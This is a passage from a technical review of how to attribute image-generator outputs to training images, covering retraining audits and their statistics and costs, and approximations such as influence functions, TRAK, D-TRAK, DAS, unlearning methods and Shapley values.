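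An output's composition could therefore come from patterns shared by the whole collection, while its small details depend on particular photographs. A distance measured over the whole picture might miss those details. But the disagreement at low noise does not prove that individual photographs caused the details. Pavlova and Wei's models were poor at removing very small amounts of noise, so some of the disagreement may be error. Training a second model on the same photographs would show how much of the disagreement comes from randomness in training.

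### What fixed noise can hide

Emmerling and colleagues ran their injected-noise test on face models from Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment. The models had no training photographs in common but had learned similar rules for generating faces, and the injected noise determined which face they generated.

A test that holds the noise fixed is suited to checking whether one particular output depended on a training unit. But it can miss a drop in how often the generator makes similar images, which an auditor can detect only by counting outputs over many noise sequences.

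Emmerling and colleagues also replaced one fifth of the injected noise at a time. Changes in the first and last fifths had less effect than changes in the middle, when the broad structure exists but the identity of the face is not yet fixed. If a small change at that stage can turn an output into a different picture, removing almost any unit could do the same. An auditor can check for this by slightly altering the middle portion of the noise in the original model. If that also produces a different picture, the change after retraining is weak evidence that the removed unit contributed to the original output.

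In another test, two models trained on separate sets of only 500 butterfly pictures also produced similar images when they were given the same injected noise. These models were poor at removing heavy noise, so some of the likeness may have come from the noise rather than from anything they had learned. Fixed noise can therefore lead to similar outputs even when the training data do not overlap.

### Deduplicating before training

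One remedy is to retrain the generator on a single copy of each picture. If one copy is enough for the generator to reproduce the poster, the leave-one-out effect of that copy rises from 0 to 1. If the generator needs three copies, it can no longer reproduce the poster, so the auditor has no disputed output to test. In both cases, the auditor is examining a different generator from the one that made the disputed picture.

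Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decay happens because the most important features are repeated throughout the training data. If they are right, deduplication could make outputs easier to attribute, even though it is generally thought to reduce memorisation. They also expect attribution decay in other types of generator, since the redundancy is in the data. A direct test would compare the counterfactual radius for ensembles trained on collections with and without duplicates, using the same number of images in each because training set size also affects the radius.

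Deduplication may bring only limited improvement, because different pictures still have patterns in common. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had already filtered out duplicates, and their models still generated nearly identical faces after training on separate photographs.

### Removing a whole cluster

Leave-group-out retraining removes an image along with any others that could stand in for it, then retrains the generator on the rest of the original data. Removing all five copies of the poster changes the output, no matter how many copies the generator needs to produce it. This is the main reason to remove groups when data overlap, but the group must be complete enough. If one copy is enough to produce the output, missing a single copy brings the measured effect back to 0, whereas if the generator needs three, the auditor can miss two and still detect the effect.

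A looser similarity search finds more near-copies and derivatives, but it also removes images that merely show the same subject. The output might then change because the generator has seen fewer posters. As a control, the auditor can retrain with the same number of other posters removed instead. The result would point to the disputed poster only if removing the suspected copies changed the output more than the control did.

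Random subsets are also more useful when each cluster enters or leaves as a whole. If ten copies each have a separate 50% chance of inclusion, only about one model in 1,000 will train without any of them, compared with half of the models if the ten are included or excluded together. This measures the effect of the whole cluster, which can be divided between identical copies only by a convention such as equal shares.

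### Generators trained without art

Removing an entire category should also remove most of the similar images that could make up for the loss of any one of them. For *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on 9.1 million photographs after using caption keywords and an image-similarity search to filter out art. They trained the image-compression network from scratch on the same photographs and used a text encoder that had never been trained on images, so that no visual knowledge of art could enter through a pretrained component.

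They then trained a small add-on for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings. In a user study, 76% of participants preferred the style of the resulting pictures to that of pictures Stable Diffusion made from the artist's name. The photograph-trained generator won only 31.5% of comparisons against another technique, which used Stable Diffusion to copy the style of reference images. That technique's style score fell from 0.47 on Stable Diffusion to 0.22 on the photograph-trained generator, so it clearly benefited from Stable Diffusion's earlier training on art.

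A generator can therefore imitate an artist without training on a large collection of art, but Ren and colleagues still had to supply some of the artist's paintings. They needed far fewer than the 200 to 600 images that Verma and colleagues estimated. One likely reason is that the add-on learned only one artist's style, whereas Stable Diffusion learned each style among hundreds of millions of other images.

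The experiment also qualifies Dai's remark that the model would not exist if all art were removed. A generator trained almost entirely without art does exist, although it needs examples before it can imitate a painter. A manual check of 10,000 images that passed the filter found about 70 that still contained some kind of art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. At that rate, the full training set would contain about 65,000 such images.

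Ren and colleagues also used an attribution method to find the training images that contributed most to several outputs. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top images were photographs. They did not remove those images and retrain, so these results are only weak evidence that the photographs were necessary.

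### How the choice of group decides the verdict

Suppose a training set contains an artist's own file of a swimming pool painting, four exact copies from poster shops, ten photographs of rooms with a print of it on the wall, and three parodies. Suppose also that the generator can reproduce the painting if it was trained on at least one of the five identical files or at least eight of the photographs. The parodies do not help.

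| Images removed | Does the painting still appear? |
|---|---|
| The artist's own file | Yes |
| Everything the artist published | Yes |
| All five identical files | Yes |
| The five files and the ten photographs | No |
| Every image that includes a swimming pool | No |

A developer could truthfully report that removing all of the artist's published works changed nothing, while the artist could truthfully report that removing the files and photographs of the painting made it disappear from the generator's output. To prevent either side from choosing a convenient group of images, they would have to agree on the group before retraining and match it to the claim being tested. Removing the artist's published works tests whether the developer needed those particular files. Testing whether the generator needed the painting's content also requires removing the copies and photographs, whoever made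 them.

Under Halpern's definitions, a cause may not include anything unnecessary, which suggests a way to narrow groups that are too broad. If removing every image of a swimming pool changes the output, an auditor can put some of the images back, retrain, and see whether the painting returns. The parodies, the unrelated pools and seven of the photographs could go back without restoring it. That leaves the five identical files and three photographs as a minimal cause, though any three of the ten photographs would do. Each attempt requires another training run.

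Dai and Gifford conclude that only groups coarser than people or artists could avoid attribution decay. The swimming-pool example suggests that images could instead be grouped by shared content across creators. Such a group could be much smaller than an artist's complete works and still include the copies that removing those works would miss.

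## How many training runs does an audit need, and what would they cost?

An auditor has to retrain the generator each time they try to narrow down the group of images behind an output. A single run can be misleading because retraining changes the generator's output even when no images are removed. Before attributing a change to the removed images, the auditor has to measure this variation by retraining several times on the full dataset. They also have to retrain several times without the images. These repeated runs account for most of an audit's cost.

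### Sources of training noise

A diffusion model starts training from random parameters, takes the images in random order and adds fresh noise to them at every step. Large training jobs also split the arithmetic between several graphics processors (GPUs), which may round the results differently each time. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of a generator on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seeds, and calculated the FID of ten sets of pictures from each. The average FID was 34.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between training runs but only 0.14 between sets from the same model. Generating more pictures from one retrained model is therefore no substitute for retraining again.

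Changing only the training noise gave a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the starting parameters and 0.22 for the image order. These effects overlap, so holding one constant reduces the variation less than you would expect from these figures. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports an extreme case among image classifiers, in which changing only the starting parameters made accuracy vary almost as much as changing every random factor (0.158% against 0.160%).

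Dufour and colleagues also retrained their generator 24 times with every seed fixed. Rounding differences still moved the parameters by 5–6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the FID fell to 0.05. Fixing every seed can remove most of the noise in FID. This is only indirect evidence about a disputed picture, because FID is calculated over a whole set of pictures and a single picture may vary more.

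A larger model would not necessarily reduce the noise. The noise stayed at roughly 1–2% of the FID for all four generator sizes that Dufour and colleagues tested. For classifiers, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that estimates of a training image's influence were noisier in larger models.

### Testing one training unit

Before training anything, the auditor chooses the training unit, the disputed output, the distance measure and the number of runs. They also need a rule for discarding failed runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) includes one run in which learning failed, and its attribution pattern looked quite different from the others. The test then has four steps:

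1. Retrain several times on the full data with new seeds. Generate a picture from each model with the disputed output's prompt and noise, and measure its distance from that output. These distances form the null distribution, which shows what to expect if the removal has no effect.
2. Retrain several times without the unit, and measure the same distances.
3. Subtract the average distance in step 1 from the average in step 2. The difference is the test statistic.
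4. Shuffle the labels "full" and "removed" among the runs in every possible way. The p-value is the share of arrangements that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Three removal runs and three full-data runs allow 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. One removal run and 19 full-data runs would give the same minimum.

The full-data runs also correct for the way people choose disputed outputs. People complain about a picture because it closely resembles a particular painting, and almost any retrained model, even one trained on the full data, will produce a picture that resembles the painting less. Comparing the original picture only with those from removal runs would count this drop in resemblance as an effect of the removal. The largest published retraining test of attribution decay, in which Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 models, had only one full-data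 model for each training set size, so it did not measure the noise floor directly.

Averages can miss some effects. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a random draw and define a training example's influence as

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(s)=\Delta\left(P_D,\;P_{D\setminus s}\right)$$

Here $P_D$ is the distribution of a measurement over training runs on the full data, and $P_{D\setminus s}$ is its distribution over runs that leave out the example $s$. The function $\Delta$ can be the difference in means or in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution's outcomes must move to match the other's. In a small regression problem, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

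An auditor can look for such changes by comparing the distances between pictures in different groups with the distances between pictures in the same group. Shuffling the group labels gives a p-value for this statistic too.

If an audit removes a large group of training images at once, it can use random deletions of equal size as a control, as in the retraining test on artworks in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026). Such deletions may have little effect. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues show generated pictures that remained strikingly similar after they discarded a random 40% of the data and retrained from scratch (*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, 2026).

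### Detecting a small effect

Suppose that pictures from full-data runs lie 20 units from the disputed output on average, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4, and that removing an artist's works increases the average distance by $\delta = 2$. The number of runs needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The value $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 if the test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. This gives $n \approx 49.5$, so the audit needs 50 runs with the artist's works and 50 without.

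Training the models in pairs, one with the works and one without, could reduce this number if both models in a pair use the same seeds. A placeholder for each missing image keeps the batches aligned, as the black pictures did in Dai and Gifford's test with 385 models. If the two distances in each pair had a correlation of 0.8, about 12 pairs would be enough. A pilot study would have to measure the correlation, because a small change early in training may grow and weaken it.

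Testing many units requires a stricter threshold. With the 744 artists in Dai and Gifford's smaller art collection, a 5% threshold would produce about 37 false alarms if no artist had any effect. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00007. All the artists can share full-data runs, but each needs its own removal runs.

| Effect of removal | Total runs for one artist | Total runs for all 744 artists |
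|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 8 | 4,500 |
| 1 standard deviation | 26 | 17,500 |
| Half a standard deviation | 100 | 70,000 |

The last figure consists of 91 removal runs for each artist and about 2,000 shared runs on the full data.

The counterfactual radius needs a similar correction because it is the largest of many distances. If an auditor retrained once for each of the 744 artists, leaving out that artist's work, and the noise were roughly normal, the largest distance would typically be about three standard deviations above the mean even if leaving out an artist had no effect.

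### The price of a run

Training costs vary between models. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 150,000 GPU-hours for the first version of Stable Diffusion. *Z-Image* (2025), Alibaba's paper on a strong recent model, reports 314,000 GPU-hours, or about $628,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

A usable generator can cost far less. Photoroom's *PRX Part 3* (2026) describes a text-to-image model trained in 24 hours on 32 GPUs for about $1,500. It follows prompts well but sometimes gets anatomy and texture wrong. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design at lower resolution and trained 21 models in about 2,581 GPU-hours, or roughly 123 each. *MiniDog* (2026) trains in about an hour on four consumer GPUs, but its subject is dog breeds.

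The table below assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation, it assumes 100 runs for one suspect group and 70,000 for all 744 artists. For the subsampled audit, it assumes 2,000 models, the number Feldman and Zhang used, each at full price.

| Generator | One run | One suspect group | Subsampled audit | Every artist separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues | $250 | $25,000 | $490,000 | $17 million |
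| PRX | $1,500 | $150,000 | $3.1 million | $110 million |
| Stable Diffusion v1 | $300,000 | $30 million | $600 million | $21 billion |
| Z-Image | $630,000 | $63 million | $1.3 billion | $44 billion |

The Stable Diffusion figures are probably too high for an audit today, since newer GPUs do more work per hour. The table also omits some costs. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2025), for instance, excludes the cost of encoding images and captions from its training price because that work is done once for many runs. An audit could likewise reuse the encoded data across its runs. Generating pictures costs little if each model makes only one, but *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites about five GPU-days for 50,000 pictures. That would cost about $240, almost as much as training one of Friedrich and colleagues' models.

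The subsampled audit is much cheaper than testing every artist separately because each model provides evidence about all of them. If the noise were no greater than in full-data runs, an auditor could detect an effect of half a standard deviation for any of the 744 artists using about 415 models, each trained on the works of a random 70% of the artists. Training them would cost about $640,000 at the PRX price. The pictures that Serrà and colleagues show suggest that random removals add little noise, but the auditor would estimate each artist's effect in a smaller training set.

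Another way to save money is to retrain once without each artist, then retest the ten artists with the largest distances using new runs. This takes about 800 runs, or $1.2 million at the PRX price. An artist whose removal had an effect of three standard deviations would have nearly an 80% chance of reaching the top ten, compared with about 4% for an effect of half a standard deviation. A diffusion ensemble would need far fewer runs, but the developer would have to build the generator as an ensemble from the start.

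Some audits of large groups of images need only a few runs. Friedrich and colleagues removed all 96,000 images that a classifier had labelled unsafe from a set of 7.94 million, and the share of unsafe outputs fell from 20.6% to 16.6%. Training with a second seed reproduced their main results to within 0.4 percentage points, so the variation between seeds was small compared with the effect. Their 21 runs would cost about $5,200 at $2 an hour.

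### Who has the necessary access?

| Design | Training data | Code and settings | Weights | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without one unit | All of it | For training and sampling | Original model, as a check | Prompt and noise; training seeds if possible |
| Subsampled audit | All of it | For training and sampling | Original model, as a check | Prompt and noise; contents of each subset |
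| Ablation | Only to identify the unit | For sampling | Every component | Prompt and noise; codewords |

A developer should have everything in the table if it kept the exact version of the data and the seeds. Outside researchers usually lack at least the data. Alibaba released Z-Image's code and weights, but the model's pool of training data included large internal collections of copyrighted images. The PRX team published its training code and settings but not the exact datasets.

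Stable Diffusion v1 is more open. CompVis names the public dataset, LAION-2B-en, and lists the number of training steps, the batch size and the learning rate. But the dataset is a list of links, and some of the images have gone offline. The model card also omits the training seeds, so an outside researcher could reproduce the training run only approximately.

A regulator or court expert would depend on what the law or a court order requires the developer to provide. If the data cannot leave the company, the expert could choose the runs and seeds and supervise the developer's training. The expert should check that the developer has supplied the real training recipe by generating ordinary pictures, with the same noise, from the original model and the models retrained on the full data. If the original model's pictures differ from the retrained models' pictures much more than the retrained models'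 pictures differ from one another, some data or settings are probably missing.

### Small models as stand-ins

An auditor with the training data but a limited budget could train smaller models on it. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this with language models in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of different sizes on ten datasets and checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low loss also did so for large ones. The losses were generally highly correlated, even when the small model used 175 times less computing power. At 370 times less, the correlation remained high on four of six test sets but was weaker on the other two, both made up of questions and answers.

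They also calculated attribution scores for image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores from a model 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest model's behaviour almost as well as those from the largest model itself, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.21 respectively. Both are low, so neither set of attribution scores predicted the effects of retraining well.

This evidence supports using small models to study large changes in the data. It gives much weaker support for using them to study one artist's works, and Khaddaj and colleagues did not test image generators. A large generator may memorise a painting that a small one learns only as part of a general style, in which case removing the painting would affect only the large generator. The small model may also fail to produce the disputed picture even with the full data, which leaves nothing to test.

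Small models are therefore better suited to choosing which artists to investigate than to ruling any out. Screening all 744 artists with models as cheap as those of Friedrich and colleagues would cost about $200,000. The auditor could then retrain the large generator without a few of the highest-ranked artists and a few of the lowest-ranked, to check whether the ranking holds for the large generator.

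## Can cheaper estimates replace retraining?

Retraining takes many runs, even with small stand-in models. Several methods avoid those runs by starting from the finished generator and estimating how it would have turned out without certain images. These methods need the generator's weights and training data, and on small generators they take between 20 minutes and two hours per picture.

### Influence functions

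Training searches for the parameters $\theta^*$ that give the lowest average loss over $N$ images. If one image $x_n$ counted slightly less in that average, the lowest point would move slightly, and calculus gives the direction and rate of the move. Extending the same straight line until the image counts for nothing gives an estimate of the retrained parameters:

$$\theta_{-n}-\theta^* \approx \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_n;\theta^*)$$

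Here $\nabla L(x_n;\theta^*)$ is the gradient of the loss on that image, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be whatever the auditor measures, such as the denoising loss on a disputed picture $x$. The predicted change in it is

$$f(x;\theta_{-n})-f(x;\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(x;\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_n;\theta^*)$$

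Statisticians call this an influence function. It is easy to check on a model whose only parameter is the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4. The formula predicts that removing the 10 would lower the average by (10 − 4)/5 = 1.2, to 2.8. The true average without the 10 is 2.5, a drop of 1.5, so the formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change.

The approximation is much rougher for an image generator because the formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, and a deep network's loss has no such simple shape. The Hessian is also far too large, with more than a quadrillion entries for a typical CIFAR-10 generator of 35.7 million parameters.

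### TRAK, D-TRAK and the Diffusion Attribution Score

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues published in 2023 for classifiers, makes the calculation manageable by compressing the gradients. It multiplies each one by a random matrix $P$, which reduces millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how well any two gradients align. With $\phi(x)=P^\top\nabla f(x;\theta^*)$ for the compressed gradient and $\Phi$ for the table of compressed gradients of all training images, the score of image $x_n$ is

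$$\tau(x,x_n)=\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_n)$$

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. TRAK also includes a weighting factor, which drops out when $f$ is the training loss. A training image scores highly if its gradient points the same way as the disputed picture's and few other training images have gradients in that direction.

For a diffusion model, the obvious choice of $f$ is the denoising loss. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, discovered by luck that other functions work better. Their method, D-TRAK, replaces the loss with the squared size of the network's noise estimate:

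$$L_{\text{simple}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2 \quad\longrightarrow\quad L_{\text{square}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

Nobody trains a generator to make its noise estimates small, and $L_{\text{square}}$ does not measure whether they are correct. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it succeeds because of how its gradient uses $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$, the term describing how the estimate changes with the parameters. The gradient of the training loss multiplies this term by the network's error, whereas the gradient of $L_{\text{square}}$ multiplies it by the whole estimate, which may preserve more of the term's information. When they blended the two functions in different proportions, the mixture equivalent to the true loss performed worst.

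Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Diffusion Attribution Score*. The loss measures how far a model is from the data, so two models can have the same loss while making different errors and generating different pictures. They generated 60 pictures, removed 1,000 random training images, retrained the model and generated the pictures again. The distance between the old and new pictures correlated at 0.26 with the difference in loss and at 0.49 with the difference between the two networks' noise estimates.

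Their Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) therefore aims at the second quantity, $\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_{-n}}(x_t,t)\|^2$. A linear approximation replaces the retrained network:

$$\tau_{\text{DAS}}(x,x_n)=\left\|\frac{g(x)^\top(G^\top G)^{-1}g(x_n)\,r_n}{1-g(x_n)^\top(G^\top G)^{-1}g(x_n)}\right\|^2$$

Here $g$ is the compressed gradient of the noise estimate itself, $G$ collects these gradients for the training set, and $r_n$ is the network's error on $x_n$. The denominator corrects for the image's own contribution to $G$. The score is a square, so it is never negative and cannot show whether an image made the output more or less likely.

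### Scoring the scores

Researchers still have to retrain models to find out whether any of these numbers are right. One common yardstick is the linear datamodeling score (LDS) that Georgiev and colleagues used. For models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ trained on random subsets $D_1,\dots,D_M$, it is

$$\text{LDS}(x)=\rho\left(\{f(x;\theta_m)\}_{m=1}^M,\;\Big\{\sum_{x_n\in D_m}\tau(x,x_n)\Big\}_{m=1}^M\right)$$

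where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Lin, Tao and colleagues used 64 random halves of each training set and measured the denoising loss, averaging the LDS over many generated pictures. The table gives their results with gradients from 100 noise levels.

| Training set | Images | Trainable parameters | Retrained models | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 (cars and horses) | 5,000 | 35.7 million | 192 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
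| CelebA faces | 5,000 | 118.8 million | 64 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| ArtBench-5 paintings | 12,500 | 25.5 million | 192 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 35.7 million | 64 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The painting generator was Stable Diffusion with a small add-on, so those scores cover only the paintings used to train the add-on, not Stable Diffusion's original training data.

DAS did best throughout, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in rank. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. Only one model was trained per subset for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so training noise would have kept the correlation below 1 even for perfect attribution scores. With 64 subsets, the LDS for a single picture has a standard error of about 0.13. Averaging over many pictures can show that one method beats another, but an auditor could not use this test to certify the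 scores for one disputed output.

D-TRAK's result affects how to read such scores. The LDS in these tests measures changes in the loss, so if the TRAK formula captured causal effects accurately, the loss should have been the best function to put into it. But D-TRAK predicted those changes better by using a function with no theoretical justification. TRAK also did better with some earlier checkpoints than with the finished model, although its derivation assumes training is complete.

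The scores are therefore better understood as predictions, and the only evidence for them is how well they have matched the results of retraining. A score twice as high as another does not mean that removing the image would have twice the effect. Theory can still help, since DAS was derived from a definition of the effect to be measured and it beat D-TRAK. But DAS relies on the same kind of linear approximation, and it matches retraining only moderately better.

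### Making the model forget the picture

Unlearning methods change the model's parameters by fine-tuning instead of predicting the change with a formula. Fine-tuning a separate copy to forget each training image would take too long. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, reverse the roles. They make the model forget the generated picture $\hat{x}$, then check which training images it now handles worse. The objective is

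$$L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta)=-L(\hat{x};\theta)+\frac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original parameters. The first term raises the loss on the generated picture. The second uses the Fisher information matrix $F$ to penalise changes that would damage everything else the model has learned. With $\theta'$ for the parameters after unlearning, a training image's score is the rise in its own loss:

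$$\tau(\hat{x},x_n)=L(x_n;\theta')-L(x_n;\theta_0)$$

For one small unlearning step, this is approximately proportional to $\nabla L(x_n)^\top F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat{x})$, which is the influence function with $F$ in place of the Hessian. Swapping the two images doesn't change the value of this expression, which is why the reversal can work. For larger steps, the symmetry is only approximate.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues tested the method on a generator trained on 118,287 captioned photographs from the COCO collection. For each of 110 generated pictures, they retrained the generator from scratch three times, leaving out the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-scoring photographs. This required 330 models for each attribution method.

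Removing the top 500 photographs raised the loss on the generated picture by 0.0056, and removing the top 4,000 raised it by 0.0098. But removing either 500 or 4,000 random photographs raised it by 0.0035. Subtracting this noise floor leaves effects of 0.0021 and 0.0063, so removing eight times as many photographs had only three times the effect.

D-TRAK did almost as well by this measure, and removing the images it selected changed the pixels of the regenerated pictures more. But when Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues used D-TRAK's substitute function in their own method, it didn't bring a similar improvement. Searching for similar images with DINO, a vision network that uses no information about the generator, achieved 60–75% of the unlearning method's effect after subtracting the noise floor.

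### MUCS

Serrà and colleagues also unlearn the generated picture, an approach called mirrored unlearning. Their method, MUCS, keeps training the model on its original data while raising the loss on the picture:

$$L_{\text{MUCS}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[L(x_n;\theta)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,[\min(L(\hat{x};\theta),\,L_{\text{null}})]$$

The limit $L_{\text{null}}$ is the loss of an untrained network, and unlearning stops when the loss on the picture reaches 95% of it. This prevents the process from damaging the model more than necessary. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2. MUCS then compares the original and unlearned models, whose losses on a training image with noise sample $j$ are $L_1^{(j)}$ and $L_2^{(j)}$:

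$$a_n=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{L_2^{(j)}-L_1^{(j)}}{|L_2^{(j)}|+|L_1^{(j)}|+\varepsilon}$$

Dividing by the sum of the losses gives a small change more weight on an image whose loss was already low. Both models and all training images share the same 100 noise samples. Without this sharing, performance on COCO fell by 19%, because random differences in noise obscured the effect of unlearning.

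In each test, Serrà and colleagues generated 20 pictures, listed the 2% of training images that the method ranked highest for each picture, removed all the listed images together and retrained the model. They did this six times for each method and dataset. The table shows the probability, averaged over four similarity measures, that a picture generated after this removal is less similar to its original than one generated after a random removal. A method no better than chance would score 0.5.

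| Training set | Parameters | MUCS | DAS | D-TRAK | Best image-similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 million | 0.897 | 0.786 | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| ArtBench-10 | 100 million | 0.843 | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.654 |
| COCO | 146 million | 0.757 | 0.715 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

In these 2026 results, MUCS performed best of the methods compared. Its lead was smallest on COCO, the most varied of the three collections, where similarity search did about as well as DAS.

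The unlearning method of Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues scored only 0.531 on COCO, although it had matched or beaten D-TRAK on several measures in their own COCO tests. One reason may be that its best version changes only the layers that link text to image, and Serrà and colleagues used a different network design. The test may also have put the method at a disadvantage, because its lists for different pictures shared about a quarter of their images on COCO, so removing them together took out fewer images than the random control did. An auditor cannot assume a method will perform as well on a new generator as it did in the published tests.

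### Estimating the effect of a whole group

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, apply unlearning to a group of training images, such as an art style. For each group $k$, they fine-tune a copy of the full model to forget it, which gives parameters $\theta^{\text{ul}}_{-k}$, and compare how well the two models explain a generated picture $x$ made from prompt $p$:

$$\text{GUDA}_k(x,p)=\text{ELBO}(x\mid p;\theta^{\text{full}})-\text{ELBO}(x\mid p;\theta^{\text{ul}}_{-k})$$

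The ELBO (evidence lower bound) is a lower limit on the log probability that a model assigns to a picture. Fine-tuning has to imitate retraining without the group, so breaking the model's ability to draw that group is not enough. When the model is given a noisy picture from the forgotten group, the training target steers it towards similar pictures from the remaining data. For generators that follow prompts, the target is the original model's output for the same prompt with a different style. A second loss term keeps the model's behaviour on the remaining data close to the original.

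GUDA has the most direct comparison with real retraining. Murata and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 generator on all ten classes, then retrained it ten times, leaving out a different class each time. For 2,048 generated pictures, they checked whether each method identified the same most influential class as retraining. GUDA matched retraining for 72.7% of pictures, DAS for 71.6%, similarity search for 66.2%, D-TRAK for 60.9% and TRAK for 11.8%. Random guessing would match for 10%. The gap between GUDA and DAS is about as large as sampling error, but GUDA took two hours in total, compared with 35 for DAS and 208 for retraining.

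The GUDA study also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 art styles and tested 16 of them. GUDA identified the same most influential style as retraining for 45.6% of 320 pictures, compared with 33.8% for similarity search. Retraining here meant repeating the fine-tuning without one style, so anything Stable Diffusion had already learned about that style remained. Each retrained model came from a single run, so some of the disagreement may be training noise.

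Shapley values could divide credit between contributors, but estimating them requires models trained on many combinations of contributors. Lin, Lu and colleagues make these cheaper by pruning the generator, which means deleting its smallest weights, and briefly fine-tuning the pruned version on each combination $S_j$. They then find the values $\beta_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_j\left[f(\theta_\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S_j}\beta_i-f(\theta_{S_j})\right]^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\beta_i=f(\theta^*)-f(\theta_\emptyset)$$

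$\theta_\emptyset$ is an untrained model, and the constraint ensures that the shares add up to the full model's gain over it. The output $f$ measures a property of the generator's pictures as a whole, such as their variety or attractiveness, so the method divides credit for overall quality and does not explain any particular picture. Pruning and fine-tuning for each combination was 5 to 19 times faster than retraining.

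On models retrained from scratch with random halves of the contributors, the Shapley estimates had an LDS of 0.61 for 20 object classes, 0.26 for 50 celebrities and 0.61 for 258 Post-Impressionist artists. Adding up D-TRAK's scores for each contributor's images gave an LDS of 0.11, −0.27 and 0.11. A negative LDS means that the predicted ranking tended to run opposite to the actual one, though D-TRAK was designed for individual images, not for properties of the whole output.

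A ranking can be good even when the effects it ranks are very small. When Lin, Lu and colleagues removed the top 40% of the artists and retrained, the measure of attractiveness fell by only 1.86%.

### How many images do the tests remove?

The removals in these tests are large, which supports Dai and Gifford's objection that such tests reveal little about individual sources.

| Test | What the researchers removed | Share of the training set |
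|---|---|---|
| LDS for D-TRAK and DAS | 2,500 to 25,000 random images | 50% |
| Removal test for D-TRAK and DAS | Top 1,000 of 5,000 images | 20% |
| Unlearning the generated picture | Top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 of 118,287 images | 0.4%, 0.8% or 3.4% |
| MUCS | Top 2% for each of 20 pictures | Up to 40% |
| GUDA on CIFAR-10 | One class of 5,000 images | 10% |
| Shapley values | Top 40% of contributors | About 40%, if contributions are equal |

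In the removal test with 5,000 images of cars and horses, the median pixel distance between original and regenerated pictures was 5.9 for TRAK's list, 9.0 for D-TRAK's and 10.6 for DAS's. Of the three sets of 1,000 images, DAS's was therefore the most influential. The result could be the same whether ten of those images caused the whole change or none had an effect on its own. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their scores with leave-one-out retraining because it would have taken too much computation. In a large training set, that comparison may reveal little anyway, since one image's effect can be smaller than the noise floor.

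On ArtBench-10, MUCS and D-TRAK shared only 36% of their top training images, yet removing the images on either method's lists changed the generated pictures more than removing random ones did. Both methods can be right about a group's effect when many images carry similar information, but an artist whose work appears on only one list would get a different answer from each method.

One can reply to Dai and Gifford that users need to know about groups. Murata and colleagues say that practitioners often want answers about styles or classes, and an auditor has to remove copies together because each can substitute for the others. These are good reasons to study groups, but they support only tests that remove the kind of group the complaint concerns. The method selects the top 1,000 images for a picture, usually from many creators. If 40 of them are by one artist, removing all 1,000 does not show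 what would happen without only those 40.

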